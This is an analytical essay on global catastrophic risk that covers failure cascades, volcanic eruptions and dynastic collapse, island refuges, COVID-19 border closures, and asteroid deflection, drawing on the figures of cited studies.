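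They list four possible causes of such a blackout: a solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work. None of these is an obviously modest shock, though researchers disagree about how much damage a severe solar storm would do. But each could harm far more people by cutting off power than it harmed directly. For example, people who never come into contact with the virus are still exposed to the pandemic if they depend on a power station whose staff have stayed at home.

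### How one failure causes others

According to the literature summary in *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, an existential catastrophe takes one decisive event, several at the same time, or a chain of events. Many small, separate events are not usually enough. The argument about modest shocks relies mainly on chains, or cascades.

Suppose that each failure causes m further failures on average. One initial failure then causes m others, those cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

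1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The total rises slowly at first and then very steeply as m approaches 1. The table also shows the effect of halving the number of initial failures, which corresponds to reducing the hazard, and the effect of halving m, which corresponds to reducing vulnerability.

| m | Expected total per initial failure | Total with half as many initial failures | Total with m halved |
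|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |

Halving the number of initial failures does more good when m, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is 0.5, but halving m does far more when m is 0.9 or 0.99. The two are equally good when m is two thirds, because the total is then 3 and either measure cuts it to 1.5. If both cost the same, reducing vulnerability is therefore better whenever m is above two thirds.

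Experience is a poor guide to m. If the number of further failures each failure causes varies randomly around m (following a Poisson distribution), about half of all cascades stop after one or two failures even when m is 0.99. Cascades average 100 failures because a few are enormous. Engineers could watch dozens of small faults stop spreading and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the system was robust.

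If each failure causes more than one other on average (m above 1), a cascade can grow very large. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) describes how cascades in such a system either die out early or become very large. Even a very large cascade usually leaves part of the system working, because new failures increasingly strike parts that have already failed. If failures spread at random, a large cascade reaches about 18 per cent of the system when m starts at 1.1, and 94 per cent when it starts at 3. To reach 99.99 per cent, each early failure would have to cause more than nine others on average.

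Electrical engineers use the same mathematics for real power grids. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes*, simulated blackouts on a standard test grid and tracked together the failed lines, the customers cut off, and the parts of the network left isolated. The grid was closer to the critical point, where m equals 1, than it appeared when they considered each problem separately.

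Suppose that each failure in the power grid causes, on average, 0.5 further power failures and 0.4 telephone failures, and that each telephone failure causes 0.5 further telephone failures and 0.4 power failures. Someone who studied only the power grid would put m, the average number of further failures each failure causes, at 0.5 and expect two failures in total, including the first. Across both networks, m is 0.9 and the expected total is ten. A government that asks each industry to assess its own weaknesses can make the same mistake.

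In these models m stays the same from one step to the next, but in a real crisis it can change. People can lower it by rerouting power, rationing fuel and repairing lines, and it can rise as stocks run out and staff become exhausted. Qi and colleagues take m to be below 1 for blackouts because every large blackout so far has ended.

### Why some systems let failures spread

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some systems are prone to cascades. One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was small, but nobody had foreseen how they would combine.

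Perrow blamed two features. One is complexity, which lets parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators don't expect. The other is tight coupling, which leaves little spare time, stock or equipment between one step and the next. Tight coupling raises m, because a failed part can bring down the next before anyone intervenes. A car factory with a month's supply of parts can lose a supplier for a week without stopping, but one that receives its parts every morning will stop the next day. Complexity makes m harder to estimate, and an extra safety device can make this worse by adding another part that can fail or mislead.

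Spare stock and idle equipment cost money, so competition tends to remove them. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* discusses a conjecture by Carreras and colleagues that power grids drift towards the critical point by themselves, but notes that it is unclear how this would happen. Competition might be part of the explanation, since companies could use up their spare capacity during quiet years and add more only after a blackout.

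Cutting the links between systems would not necessarily make people safer, because the links that spread failures also carry help. Jehn and colleagues found in their review that isolation protects an island from some catastrophes, but that even Australia, which did well across the widest range of them, would still need international trade and cooperation.

### Have modest shocks escalated in recent decades?

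A small volcanic eruption in the wrong place can now disrupt much of the world's trade. In 2010, Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland sent ash over Europe and closed its airspace. *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) compares this eruption with the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, which was about 100 times larger.

| | Eyjafjallajökull, 2010 | Pinatubo, 1991 |
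|---|---|---|
| Volcanic explosivity index | 4 | 6 |
| Economic loss | $5 billion | $374 million, or $740 million in 2021 dollars |

The smaller eruption cost almost seven times as much because its ash drifted into some of the world's busiest airspace. Mani and colleagues identify seven "pinch points" where important routes or industries lie close to volcanoes capable of moderate eruptions. Three examples show what is at stake:

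- The Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia, carries 40 per cent of world trade.
- Taiwan, where a volcanic group stands at the edge of Taipei, is home to the company that makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced computer chips.
- At least 17 undersea cables pass through the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. In 2006 an earthquake set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables there. Hong Kong lost up to 80 per cent of its communications capacity, and 11 ships took 49 days to repair the damage.

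This is strong evidence that a modest event can do damage far away, but much weaker evidence that one could cause a global catastrophe, because the losses are measured in dollars rather than deaths. Pinatubo killed hundreds of people, while the Icelandic ash killed hardly anyone, so ranking the two eruptions by deaths would reverse the order. Mani and colleagues also cite models of two larger eruptions, both rated 6 on the index. One at Merapi in Indonesia would cost the world up to $2.51 trillion in lost output over five years, and one at Mount Rainier in the United States up to $7.63 trillion. World output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so even the higher figure is less than 2 per cent of the total over five years. That would be a painful recession, but far less severe than a catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of humanity.

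Both real disruptions also ended. European airlines were flying again within about a week, and the cable ships finished their work. In cascade terms, m was below 1. Mani and colleagues define a global catastrophic risk more loosely, as an event that might damage human welfare worldwide, and by that standard their conclusion is reasonable. They sensibly advise governments to make trade and communications less fragile and less exposed to volcanoes, since nobody can prevent the eruptions.

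Another approach is to ask experts which hazards could escalate. The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, drew up a list of 302 hazards. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) then surveyed specialists about that list in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*. They received 254 usable responses and reported the ten hazards with the highest agreement.

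| Type | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, failures of or attacks on internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict, environmental damage from conflict |

Respondents also named climate change and artificial intelligence, which were not on the original list, as processes that could amplify many of the others.

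The ranking measures how many respondents agreed that a hazard could escalate, not how likely it is to do so. All 26 people who judged armed conflict thought it could escalate, while 38 of the 77 who judged flash floods thought so. A hazard needed only five responses to qualify. Five people answering by coin toss would all say yes one time in 32, so a few of the 302 hazards could reach the top by luck. That may be how harmful algal blooms got onto the list. The study describes how they kill fish, poison people who eat shellfish and threaten food supplies, but not how they could kill hundreds of millions of people.

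The list also gives only limited support to the idea that modest shocks can end in catastrophe, because nuclear war and deadly pandemics are enormous hazards in any society. Stauffer and colleagues conclude that not all hazards can become catastrophic and recommend concentrating on those that can. This is closer to the traditional focus on hazards than to Liu and colleagues' approach.

Stauffer and colleagues write that such hazards tend to grow exponentially, overwhelm the usual emergency services, and erode the trust that countries need to cooperate. Growth is exponential when m is above 1, as when each infected person infects more than one other. They suggest looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or stop the spread. These actions lower m, and they could work even if nobody had predicted how the trouble would start.

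COVID-19 severely tested the world's connections. It reached nearly every country, and governments closed much of the economy. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that it killed 6 to 20 million people and say that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times worse. Food and electricity kept flowing in most places, but a disease that killed a tenth of the workers it infected might have kept many more workers at home.

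The record of survived shocks limits how fragile the world can plausibly be, but it still allows for a serious risk of collapse. Suppose the modern world has come through 50 modest shocks, one a year, without a global collapse. If each shock had a 6 per cent chance of causing one, the probability of surviving all 50 would be below 5 per cent. If the chance were 1 per cent, that probability would be about 60 per cent, so the record is compatible with a 1 per cent risk. At that annual risk, a collapse within the next century would be more likely than not.

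### Volcanic eruptions and the fall of dynasties

History provides many more shocks and some actual collapses. In *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021) compared the dates on which 68 Chinese dynasties fell, over almost two thousand years, with 156 eruptions that left sulphate in polar ice. Large eruptions cool the climate and can weaken the summer monsoon, so harvests suffer from both cold and drought. For 62 of the 68 collapses, at least one eruption occurred in the ten years before or the two years after, with the later years included because the dates are slightly uncertain.

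Eruptions were common, so that figure is less striking than it looks. Even if they had come at random, about 44 of the 68 collapses would have had one in that period. Gao and colleagues tested for coincidence by scattering the collapse dates at random 10,000 times, and only about five of these trials had at least as many eruptions near collapses as the real record. So eruptions probably contributed to the fall of some dynasties, but certainly not to all 62.

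They then used the number of wars each year after 850 as a measure of how much stress a dynasty was already under. Small eruptions could be enough to bring down a dynasty under high stress, and larger ones could do so without much sign of earlier trouble. This is the best historical support for the idea that a smaller shock can cause collapse when a society is more fragile, although frequent wars may be an early stage of collapse as well as a cause of it.

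No Chinese dynasty fell soon after the eruptions of Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600 or Tambora in 1815, though these were among the largest. Likewise, *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* found that major droughts and famines occurred throughout the period it examined. Because they were so common, they can't by themselves explain why the Qing fell when it did.

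The late Tang dynasty shows how people can make themselves more vulnerable. According to *Hydroclimatic instability accelerated the socio-political decline of the Tang Dynasty*, farming in northern China had shifted from drought-tolerant millet to less resilient wheat and rice. When the climate became colder and drier in the late ninth century, harvests failed and the army on the northern frontier ran short of grain, while rival powers stepped up their raids. The dynasty fell in 907, though the study treats climate as only one of several causes.

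A shock can also reduce one danger while it increases another. In Egypt under the Ptolemies (305–30 BCE), volcanic eruptions weakened the African monsoon, and the Nile failed to flood the fields. *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* links these eruptions to the start of revolts and to the end of wars against the Seleucid Empire.

*Navigating polycrisis* concludes that environmental forces alone can never explain what happened to past societies. It also notes that most studies look at one society at a time, although a change of climate usually affects many. Comparing all the societies that suffered the same shock would separate the effect of vulnerability from that of the hazard much better. Jehn and colleagues cite such research on the cold period that began around 536, when societies with broad political participation and decentralised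 decisions tended to fare better. This is a correlation, and the societies also differed in many other ways.

### Why a collapse need not lead to extinction

Most of these collapses were changes of government. Gao and colleagues note that some Chinese dynasties fell amid terrible fighting and loss of life, while others gave way to new rulers who kept much of the bureaucracy and economy running. Warfare usually declined quickly afterwards. The victor could claim divine approval under the "mandate of heaven", and this may have helped to restore order. A modest shock can therefore help to end a regime, but in none of these cases did one destroy a whole people.

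Extinction is far harder to bring about. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviewed the causes that researchers consider plausible and judged extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined. People live in almost every environment on Earth. A catastrophe would have to kill nearly all of them and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or have children. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, and the survivors' descendants still live there. If a global collapse killed 99.9 per cent of humanity, about eight million people would remain, roughly as many as may have lived on Earth before farming began.

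A modest shock could cause an existential catastrophe without causing extinction, by setting off a global collapse from which the survivors never rebuilt. Suppose there is one modest shock a year, one in 1,000 of these shocks causes a global collapse, and one in 20 global collapses is permanent. The chance of an existential catastrophe from this source is then about 0.5 per cent a century. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk depends on whether the survivors can recover.

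Nobody has good evidence on whether civilisation would recover from a global collapse. Past societies that collapsed usually had neighbours who preserved useful knowledge and could trade with or conquer them. Liu and colleagues point out that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one, so a global collapse might leave no such neighbours. Survivors would also find less coal and metal ore near the surface than their ancestors did, although they could salvage metal and books from the ruins.

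A second disaster might also wipe out a weakened population. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins suggest that a world recovering from nuclear war might lack the resources to deflect an asteroid. Natural disasters of that size are very rare, though. They cite an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000. Over a thousand years of recovery, that comes to less than one in 870.

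The risk researcher Seth Baum argues that this estimate ignores the fragility of modern civilisation. His objection is weaker for survivors who no longer depend on power grids and world trade, since early humans also managed without them. But unlike early humans, most people today don't know how to hunt, gather and make their own tools.

A second disaster caused by humans is a greater concern because the first could make it more likely. A government overwhelmed by famine might lose control of its nuclear weapons or stop supervising laboratories that store dangerous viruses. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that a civilisation that avoids lesser catastrophes will be far better placed to deal with any threat that could cause extinction.

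## Whether exposure to a global hazard can be reduced

Everyone is, by definition, exposed to a truly global hazard. Because exposure is eight billion people under every plan, it doesn't help in choosing between plans, so some people who study global catastrophes ignore it.

Cooke replies that catastrophes happen to particular people in particular places, so it may be possible to put some people out of reach, for instance in island refuges. Even when a hazard would reach everybody, Cooke thinks it is worth asking how people came to be exposed. For example, nobody is exposed to a hostile superintelligent AI until somebody builds it, and people could intervene at any step toward building it.

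One reader replied that a few edge cases don't justify including exposure in a framework for existential risk. The AI example partly supports this objection. If the hazard is the event that begins the harm, most of the steps towards building such a system concern the hazard, though keeping the system off the internet would reduce exposure.

Keeping a pandemic out of a few islands could prevent human extinction even if it barely reduced expected deaths. Australia and New Zealand, for example, have about 33 million people, or 0.4 per cent of humanity. If a pandemic would kill everyone it reached, and these two countries were certain to keep it out, expected deaths would fall by only 0.4 per cent, but the pandemic could no longer cause extinction.

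### Exposure as an interface

Liu and colleagues keep exposure in the formula but redefine it as the "reaction surface" between a hazard and a vulnerability, rather than what a hazard can reach. This surface is the number, scope and nature of the points where the hazard and the vulnerability meet. They distinguish four kinds of exposure.

| Kind | How people come to be exposed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
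| Ontological | They live on Earth | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, hostile aliens |
| Indirect | Something built or done for another purpose exposes them indirectly | Synthetic biology, nuclear power, overfishing |
| Direct | Something built or done for another purpose exposes them directly | War, radio messages to aliens, deforestation |
| Intentional | Somebody maintains the exposure on purpose | Nuclear and biological weapons kept as a deterrent |

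They also divide the indirect and direct kinds according to whether human society or the natural environment is exposed.

This scheme draws attention to how a hazard reaches people. For example, people can't do anything about hostile aliens, if any exist, but can stop sending messages that reveal Earth's location. As a more practical example, Liu and colleagues count the internet and world energy markets as exposures, because a failure in either can harm people far from where it began.

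A "reaction surface", however, has no unit when used as a factor in a calculation. The categories also overlap with those for vulnerability. AI is on both lists, and a centralised power grid counts as a vulnerability while the energy market it belongs to counts as an exposure. Multiplying the two factors therefore risks counting the same weakness twice. The standard meaning of exposure avoids this and can still include indirect routes.

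### Why people stay in exposed places

New Orleans lies between the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Pontchartrain, on the banks of the Mississippi. After Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005, some people argued for abandoning it. Instead, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding it and gave residents incentives to return, although it knew the city would remain unsafe even with better defences.

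Liu and colleagues use New Orleans as an example of intentional exposure, or at least of exposure that people accept knowingly or recklessly. "Knowingly" fits better, because people move back to New Orleans despite the risk of flooding, whereas a government that keeps nuclear weapons as a deterrent intends them to threaten somebody. Liu and colleagues accept that people have legitimate reasons of culture, history, identity and economy for living in dangerous places such as New Orleans, Tehran, Kathmandu, San Francisco and Port-au-Prince. Someone who left New Orleans for good would certainly lose a home and neighbours, and might avoid a flood that was decades away.

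They suggest that governments at every level make similar choices. If so, people will resist measures that reduce exposure worldwide, even when everyone understands the danger, because the routes that carry a hazard also carry trade, visitors and family. A global hazard also leaves eight billion people with nowhere else to go, whereas the people of New Orleans could have moved to other American cities.

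### Is any country out of reach?

In their review, Jehn and colleagues consider three kinds of global catastrophe: a sudden loss of sunlight, which could follow a nuclear war, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact; a loss of infrastructure across a continent or more; and a biological catastrophe such as an extreme pandemic.

Jehn and colleagues searched a database in October 2024 and found 3,200 records. One reviewer screened the titles and abstracts and kept 551, and three reviewers skimmed these and kept 147. Reading those in full left 75. The search had missed much relevant work, for instance on volcanoes, because the researchers who wrote it don't use the vocabulary of global catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues therefore invited specialists to join them, and the team added 77 documents without a shared search method, for a total of 152.

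They found no country that could withstand every catastrophe, because many features that protect a country from one kind make another kind worse.

| Feature | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remote location | The country can close its borders to a disease | Help is far away if infrastructure fails |
| Large industrial base | Factories can switch to making food if sunlight falls | Industry relies on digital systems and long supply chains |
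| Modern, connected networks | They help to track disease, and power grids can support one another | Cyberattacks and cascades can spread through them |
| Farming with little fertiliser | Harvests hold up if fertiliser factories stop | Lower yields leave less food to spare |
| Alliance with a nuclear power | It may deter an attack | The country becomes a likelier target |

Australia came out best overall and is the only country that the documents explicitly describe as resilient to all three kinds of global hazard. It lies in the Southern Hemisphere, where no country has nuclear weapons, and it grows plenty of food in several climate zones. It has a substantial industrial base, can forecast solar storms, and can easily close its borders. But it depends on imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target.

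A country can shut out travellers and still let in cargo, as Australia and New Zealand did during COVID-19. This works only while people elsewhere are still making and shipping the goods the country needs. If a pandemic kept workers out of factories worldwide, an island that avoided the virus could run out of medicine.

Even within Australia, the safest place depends on the hazard. Jehn and colleagues suggest that Tasmania might be "a refuge in a refuge" if sunlight were greatly reduced, because it is an island with a temperate climate and productive farms. But it is also in one of the zones where solar storms are most likely to damage power grids, along with New Zealand, Canada and Scandinavia.

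The country comparisons are weak evidence, as the reviewers largely acknowledge. They rest on how often the documents mentioned a country, plus the reviewers' own inferences, which favours well-studied countries. A small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and one of them, Matt Boyd, also co-wrote the review. The reviewers counted a feature as protective after a single mention, whether the evidence came from data, a model or theory. They list Switzerland and Uruguay as good places to survive a loss of infrastructure based only on their own inference. National comparisons also hide large differences between the countryside and cities, which need constant deliveries.

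Jehn and colleagues call their results illustrative and don't offer a definitive ranking. Their more useful finding may be that most of what a government can improve, such as food stocks, hospitals and honest administration, reduces vulnerability rather than exposure. The main exception is border control, which reduces exposure. A country's exposure depends largely on its latitude, its distance from volcanoes and whether it is an island, which a government can't change.

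### Closing borders against COVID-19

*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared age-adjusted excess deaths across 193 countries in 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from earlier years.

| Countries | Number | Excess deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Islands | 48 | 64.8 |
| All others | 145 | 194.3 |
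| High-income region | 35 | 27.8 |
| Those with an explicit policy of excluding or eliminating the virus | 5 | −2.1 |

The islands had a third of the death rate of other countries, although Jehn and colleagues note that the islands were generally less prepared for epidemics. But high-income countries did better than the islands, so some of the gap may reflect the many poor countries on the mainland. The five countries in the last row were Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. As China shows, a country doesn't have to be an island to keep a virus out for a long time.

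Among islands that at some point banned arrivals from everywhere, longer bans went with fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.62). Elsewhere the correlation was −0.13 and could easily be due to chance. This makes sense because a virus can cross a land border in many more places than it can enter an island.

Longer bans seem to have helped poor islands most. Among islands in the poorest third of countries, the eight with shorter bans had about 153 excess deaths per 100,000 people, while the seven with longer bans had 12. Among islands in the richest third, both groups had about 29. The risk formula predicts this pattern, since keeping a virus out saves more lives where it would kill a larger fraction of the people it reached.

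These figures are less reliable than they look. Six Pacific countries with long bans are all estimated to have had exactly zero excess deaths, which looks more like an assumption than six separate counts. Most of the seven poor islands are probably among them. The six countries had little COVID-19 in those years, so figures near zero are plausible, but identical zeros make the link between bans and deaths look more consistent than it was.

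Nine islands never banned all arrivals, and they averaged only 27.5 excess deaths per 100,000. Some relied on quarantine. Antigua and Barbuda, for example, sent arrivals to approved hotels and had fewer deaths than expected. Boyd and colleagues could adjust for government corruption on only 19 islands, and when they did, the link between longer bans and fewer deaths was no longer statistically significant. Low corruption may therefore explain part of the success of border closures, but the sample is too small to separate the two effects.

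The bans had no clear economic cost for islands. But among the richest third of all countries, those with longer bans had slower economic growth.

New Zealand's full border ban lasted 709 days and ended in February 2022. COVID-19 then spread widely, but most people had already been vaccinated in a campaign that began a year earlier. Total deaths since the start of 2020 stayed below the expected number until April 2023. Closing the border only postponed exposure, but the delay saved lives because vaccination reduced vulnerability in the meantime. This success depended on vaccines imported from countries that had not kept the virus out.

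*Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, a cost-benefit study from before COVID-19, found plausible conditions under which an island nation should close its borders. Whether closure was justified depended mainly on how many people the pandemic would otherwise kill. If the closure was long or trade losses were heavy, only a deadlier pandemic would justify it, so the study recommended that governments plan ways to keep imports and exports moving.

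### Refuges for a few survivors

Closing a border protects people only from hazards that travellers carry. In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) proposed a refuge that would protect a small group from almost any hazard, including unforeseen ones. About 150 people would live underground, far from cities, with a small nuclear reactor and indoor farms that could feed them for decades. They would also have the tools and manuals to restart industry.

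People would have to live in an underground refuge all the time, because if they went in only when a pandemic began, someone might already carry a disease that takes a long time to cause symptoms. Few people would agree to spend their whole lives underground, so the government would draft citizens at random, as it does for juries, and replace them every year or so with others who had spent a few weeks in quarantine.

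This rotation weakens the protection. A disease that spread unnoticed for three months would have about a one in four chance of overlapping with a yearly changeover, and a few weeks of quarantine might not reveal it. Two refuges that changed their residents six months apart would largely solve the problem, because at least one would have stayed sealed while the disease spread unnoticed. Jebari also wants the location to be a state secret, which would be hard to keep if 150 ordinary citizens went home every year.

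In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) doubts that refuges would add much. A refuge would help only if a global catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could then help civilisation recover when people outside could not. Many catastrophes fail one of the last two conditions. A hostile AI or an alien invader could hunt down the people in the refuge, while an earthquake or hurricane would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere. A refuge would also help little if the environment were permanently ruined.

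Beckstead found only two proposed catastrophes in which a refuge's residents might be the only survivors: a disease engineered to kill everyone, and nuclear bombs designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt around the world. Even in these cases, some people outside would probably survive. Submarine crews of more than 100 people can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples prefer to be left alone and already know how to live without modern technology.

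These groups are imperfect substitutes. Submarine crews have traditionally been all male, and isolated peoples might never rebuild an industrial society. Isolation has also made these peoples more vulnerable, because many of them lack resistance to diseases common elsewhere, and a single infected visitor could do terrible harm.

The disagreement about refuges depends partly on whether the existing isolated groups would all die from the same cause. Suppose each of 100 such groups had a 5 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one survived would be over 99 per cent, and a refuge could raise it by less than one percentage point. But a long loss of sunlight would threaten all of them in the same way. A refuge therefore adds most if it protects people by means these groups lack, such as stored food and filtered air.

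Jebari argues that a refuge is worth having because the next danger may be one nobody has imagined. Beckstead replies that refuges fail against most known dangers for general reasons that probably apply to unknown ones too. That is a fair starting assumption, though an unknown danger could be an exception. Beckstead accepts that a refuge might help in a food crisis or social collapse by keeping skilled people, food and equipment in one isolated place, but conjectures, without arguing the point in detail, that better biosecurity, nuclear security and plans for producing food in a crisis would do more.

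### Protecting most people

Jebari's refuge is meant to save humanity, not to save as many lives as possible, so whether it is worth building depends heavily on how much one values future generations. It is an extremely expensive way to save people alive today. Jebari compares its cost to that of a large submarine, about $2 billion, or roughly $13 million per resident. At that price, places for eight billion people would cost about a thousand years of world output.

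Cheaper shelters can protect many more people, but from fewer dangers. According to figures Beckstead cites, Switzerland's bunkers have room for its entire population of 7.6 million, with a million places to spare. The bunkers hold food for only four and a half months, so they would be useful during the weeks of dangerous fallout after a nuclear war but not enough for years of failed harvests.

Reducing most people's exposure is most feasible when a hazard reaches them through something that can be switched off. A solar storm damages a power grid by driving electric currents through it, and Jehn and colleagues note that a grid is much less likely to be damaged if operators shut it down beforehand. With enough warning, operators could cause a blackout of a day or two to spare hundreds of millions of people one that lasts months. They would have to accept some false alarms and be able to restart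 the grid afterwards.

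## Removing the hazard or preparing for it: four global cases

Almost nobody can avoid exposure to a global hazard, so the practical choice is usually between acting on the hazard and reducing vulnerability. Asteroids, large volcanic eruptions, nuclear winter and smallpox show how much the better choice varies. Any of the first three could bring years of weak sunlight and failed harvests. But people can deflect some asteroids and have no proven way to stop an eruption, while countries can't rule out nuclear war without their enemies' agreement.

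### Asteroids

Astronomers can predict where an asteroid will be decades from now, which nobody can do for an earthquake or an epidemic. A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night, and an asteroid appears as a dot that moves against the stars. Astronomers use later sightings to determine its orbit, then project the orbit forward by computer to check whether the asteroid will hit the Earth.

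Early projections of an asteroid's path are imprecise and can cause alarm. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. By February 2025 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 had reached about 3 per cent, but within days it fell almost to zero. Each new sighting narrowed the range of possible paths. While the Earth was still within that range, it filled a growing share of the range, so the estimated probability rose until new sightings ruled out the paths that hit the Earth.

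*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) reports that astronomers have found more than 90 per cent of large near-Earth objects, and that none of those found is on course to hit the Earth. "Large" here means about a kilometre or more across, roughly the size at which an impact could darken the sky worldwide. By 2025, astronomers had found a little under half of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which could destroy a city.

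Finding an asteroid shows whether anyone needs to deflect it, but doesn't change its path. If a kilometre-wide asteroid hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, and astronomers have found 95 per cent of them and ruled out an impact from those, the chance of a surprise impact this year is about one in 10 million.

NASA tested deflection on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft, weighing about 580 kilograms, hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres a second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. NASA chose a pair because telescopes could time the smaller asteroid's orbit from regular dips in the pair's brightness. The impact shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours 55 minutes, by 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success.

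The impact changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second. Debris flying back from the crater supplied most of this push, which was probably two to five times what the collision alone would have given. A more solid asteroid might throw off less debris, so one test can't show how well the method would work on another target.

Such a small push is enough only if it comes early. As a rule of thumb, an asteroid's shift along its orbit is about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push, because the new speed also changes how long each orbit takes. With a change of 2.7 millimetres a second, the shift grows by about 256 kilometres a year. To turn a direct hit into a miss, the asteroid must shift by roughly the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, so a single push like DART's would have to come about 25 years before the impact. Ten such pushes together would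 have to come about two and a half years before it.

An asteroid a kilometre across has nearly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so DART would shift it by less than a kilometre a year. Engineers have proposed exploding a nuclear weapon beside an asteroid of that size, but nobody has tested this in space. Comets from the outer solar system can arrive with only months of warning. Deflection has worked on an asteroid of the size that threatens a city or a country, while protection against larger ones comes mostly from searching for them and finding no threat.

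Asteroids are the strongest case for removing a hazard. Deflecting an asteroid would prevent both the blast and the famine. Food stores would save only people who survived the blast and would otherwise starve, and nothing people could build would protect most of humanity from an asteroid ten kilometres wide. DART cost about $325 million, and NASA plans to launch its next survey telescope, NEO Surveyor, by 2028 at a cost of more than $1.2 billion. These are small sums for a danger that could kill a large share of humanity.

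Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, surveyed research on the harm an asteroid impact would do and found too little data to determine how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. He concluded that governments should consider a wide range of outcomes and reduce the danger more aggressively.

Reducing vulnerability is the better approach to very small asteroids. Objects that explode with the force of a nuclear weapon arrive every few years to every few decades, too often and with too little warning to deflect them all. They seldom hurt anyone, but a government might mistake one for an attack. Baum (2022) counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which such an explosion prompted some military reaction. Identifying these explosions quickly and reliably would reduce the danger of mistaking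 one for an attack.

### Large volcanic eruptions

Tambora in Indonesia erupted in 1815 and killed an estimated 100,000 people nearby. Its sulphur formed droplets high in the atmosphere that blocked sunlight, and the world cooled by about a degree. Crops failed widely the next year, and famine, uprisings and epidemics followed, according to the University of Cambridge's account of an article by volcano researchers Lara Mani and Mike Cassidy. They put the chance of another eruption of this size in the next hundred years at one in six.

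That figure comes from ice cores in Greenland and Antarctica, where snow buries sulphate from large eruptions in datable layers. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, searched three cores from each place for the period between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago. When the same eruption left sulphate at both poles, they estimated how much sunlight it had blocked. In about 43,000 usable years, they found 69 eruptions with a larger effect on the climate than Tambora, or one every 625 years. Other records give different rates.

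| Record | Eruptions per 1,000 years | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Rock and ash deposits, last 125,000 years | 0.3 | 3% |
| Ice cores, 60,000 to 9,000 years ago | 1.6 | 15% |
| Ice cores, last 2,500 years | 2.4 | 21% |

The chances in the last column assume that eruptions come at random. "One in six" is 100 divided by 625, which slightly overstates the chance because some centuries have two eruptions. In a doctoral thesis that also uses more recent ice, Lin estimates an average gap of 434 years and a chance of about 19 per cent.

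The gap between 3 and 15 per cent arises partly because geologists rank eruptions by how much material they throw out, while ice cores record sulphur. An eruption can be rich in sulphur without being enormous. Geologists also miss old eruptions whose deposits have eroded or lie under the sea. Sulphur matters more for harvests than the amount of material, so ice cores are the better guide to the danger of famine. But the estimates of blocked sunlight are uncertain, since the three methods Lin and colleagues tried give results that differ by a factor of up to 2.8.

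Much larger eruptions are rarer. Lin and colleagues found three that affected the climate at least as much as New Zealand's Oruanui eruption did about 25,000 years ago. This implies that the chance of such an eruption is about 0.7 per cent a century.

Nobody has a proven way to prevent a large eruption or make it smaller. Mani and Cassidy want research on manipulating the magma under active volcanoes and on countering the particles that an eruption puts into the stratosphere. Mani points out that deflecting asteroids also seemed inconceivable until recently. However, the engineers who planned DART understood how a collision would move an asteroid, while volcanologists can't yet predict how a magma chamber would respond to interference. A failed attempt might set off the eruption. Volcanologists also don't know where to intervene, because they have located only a handful of the 97 large eruptions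 of the last 60,000 years.

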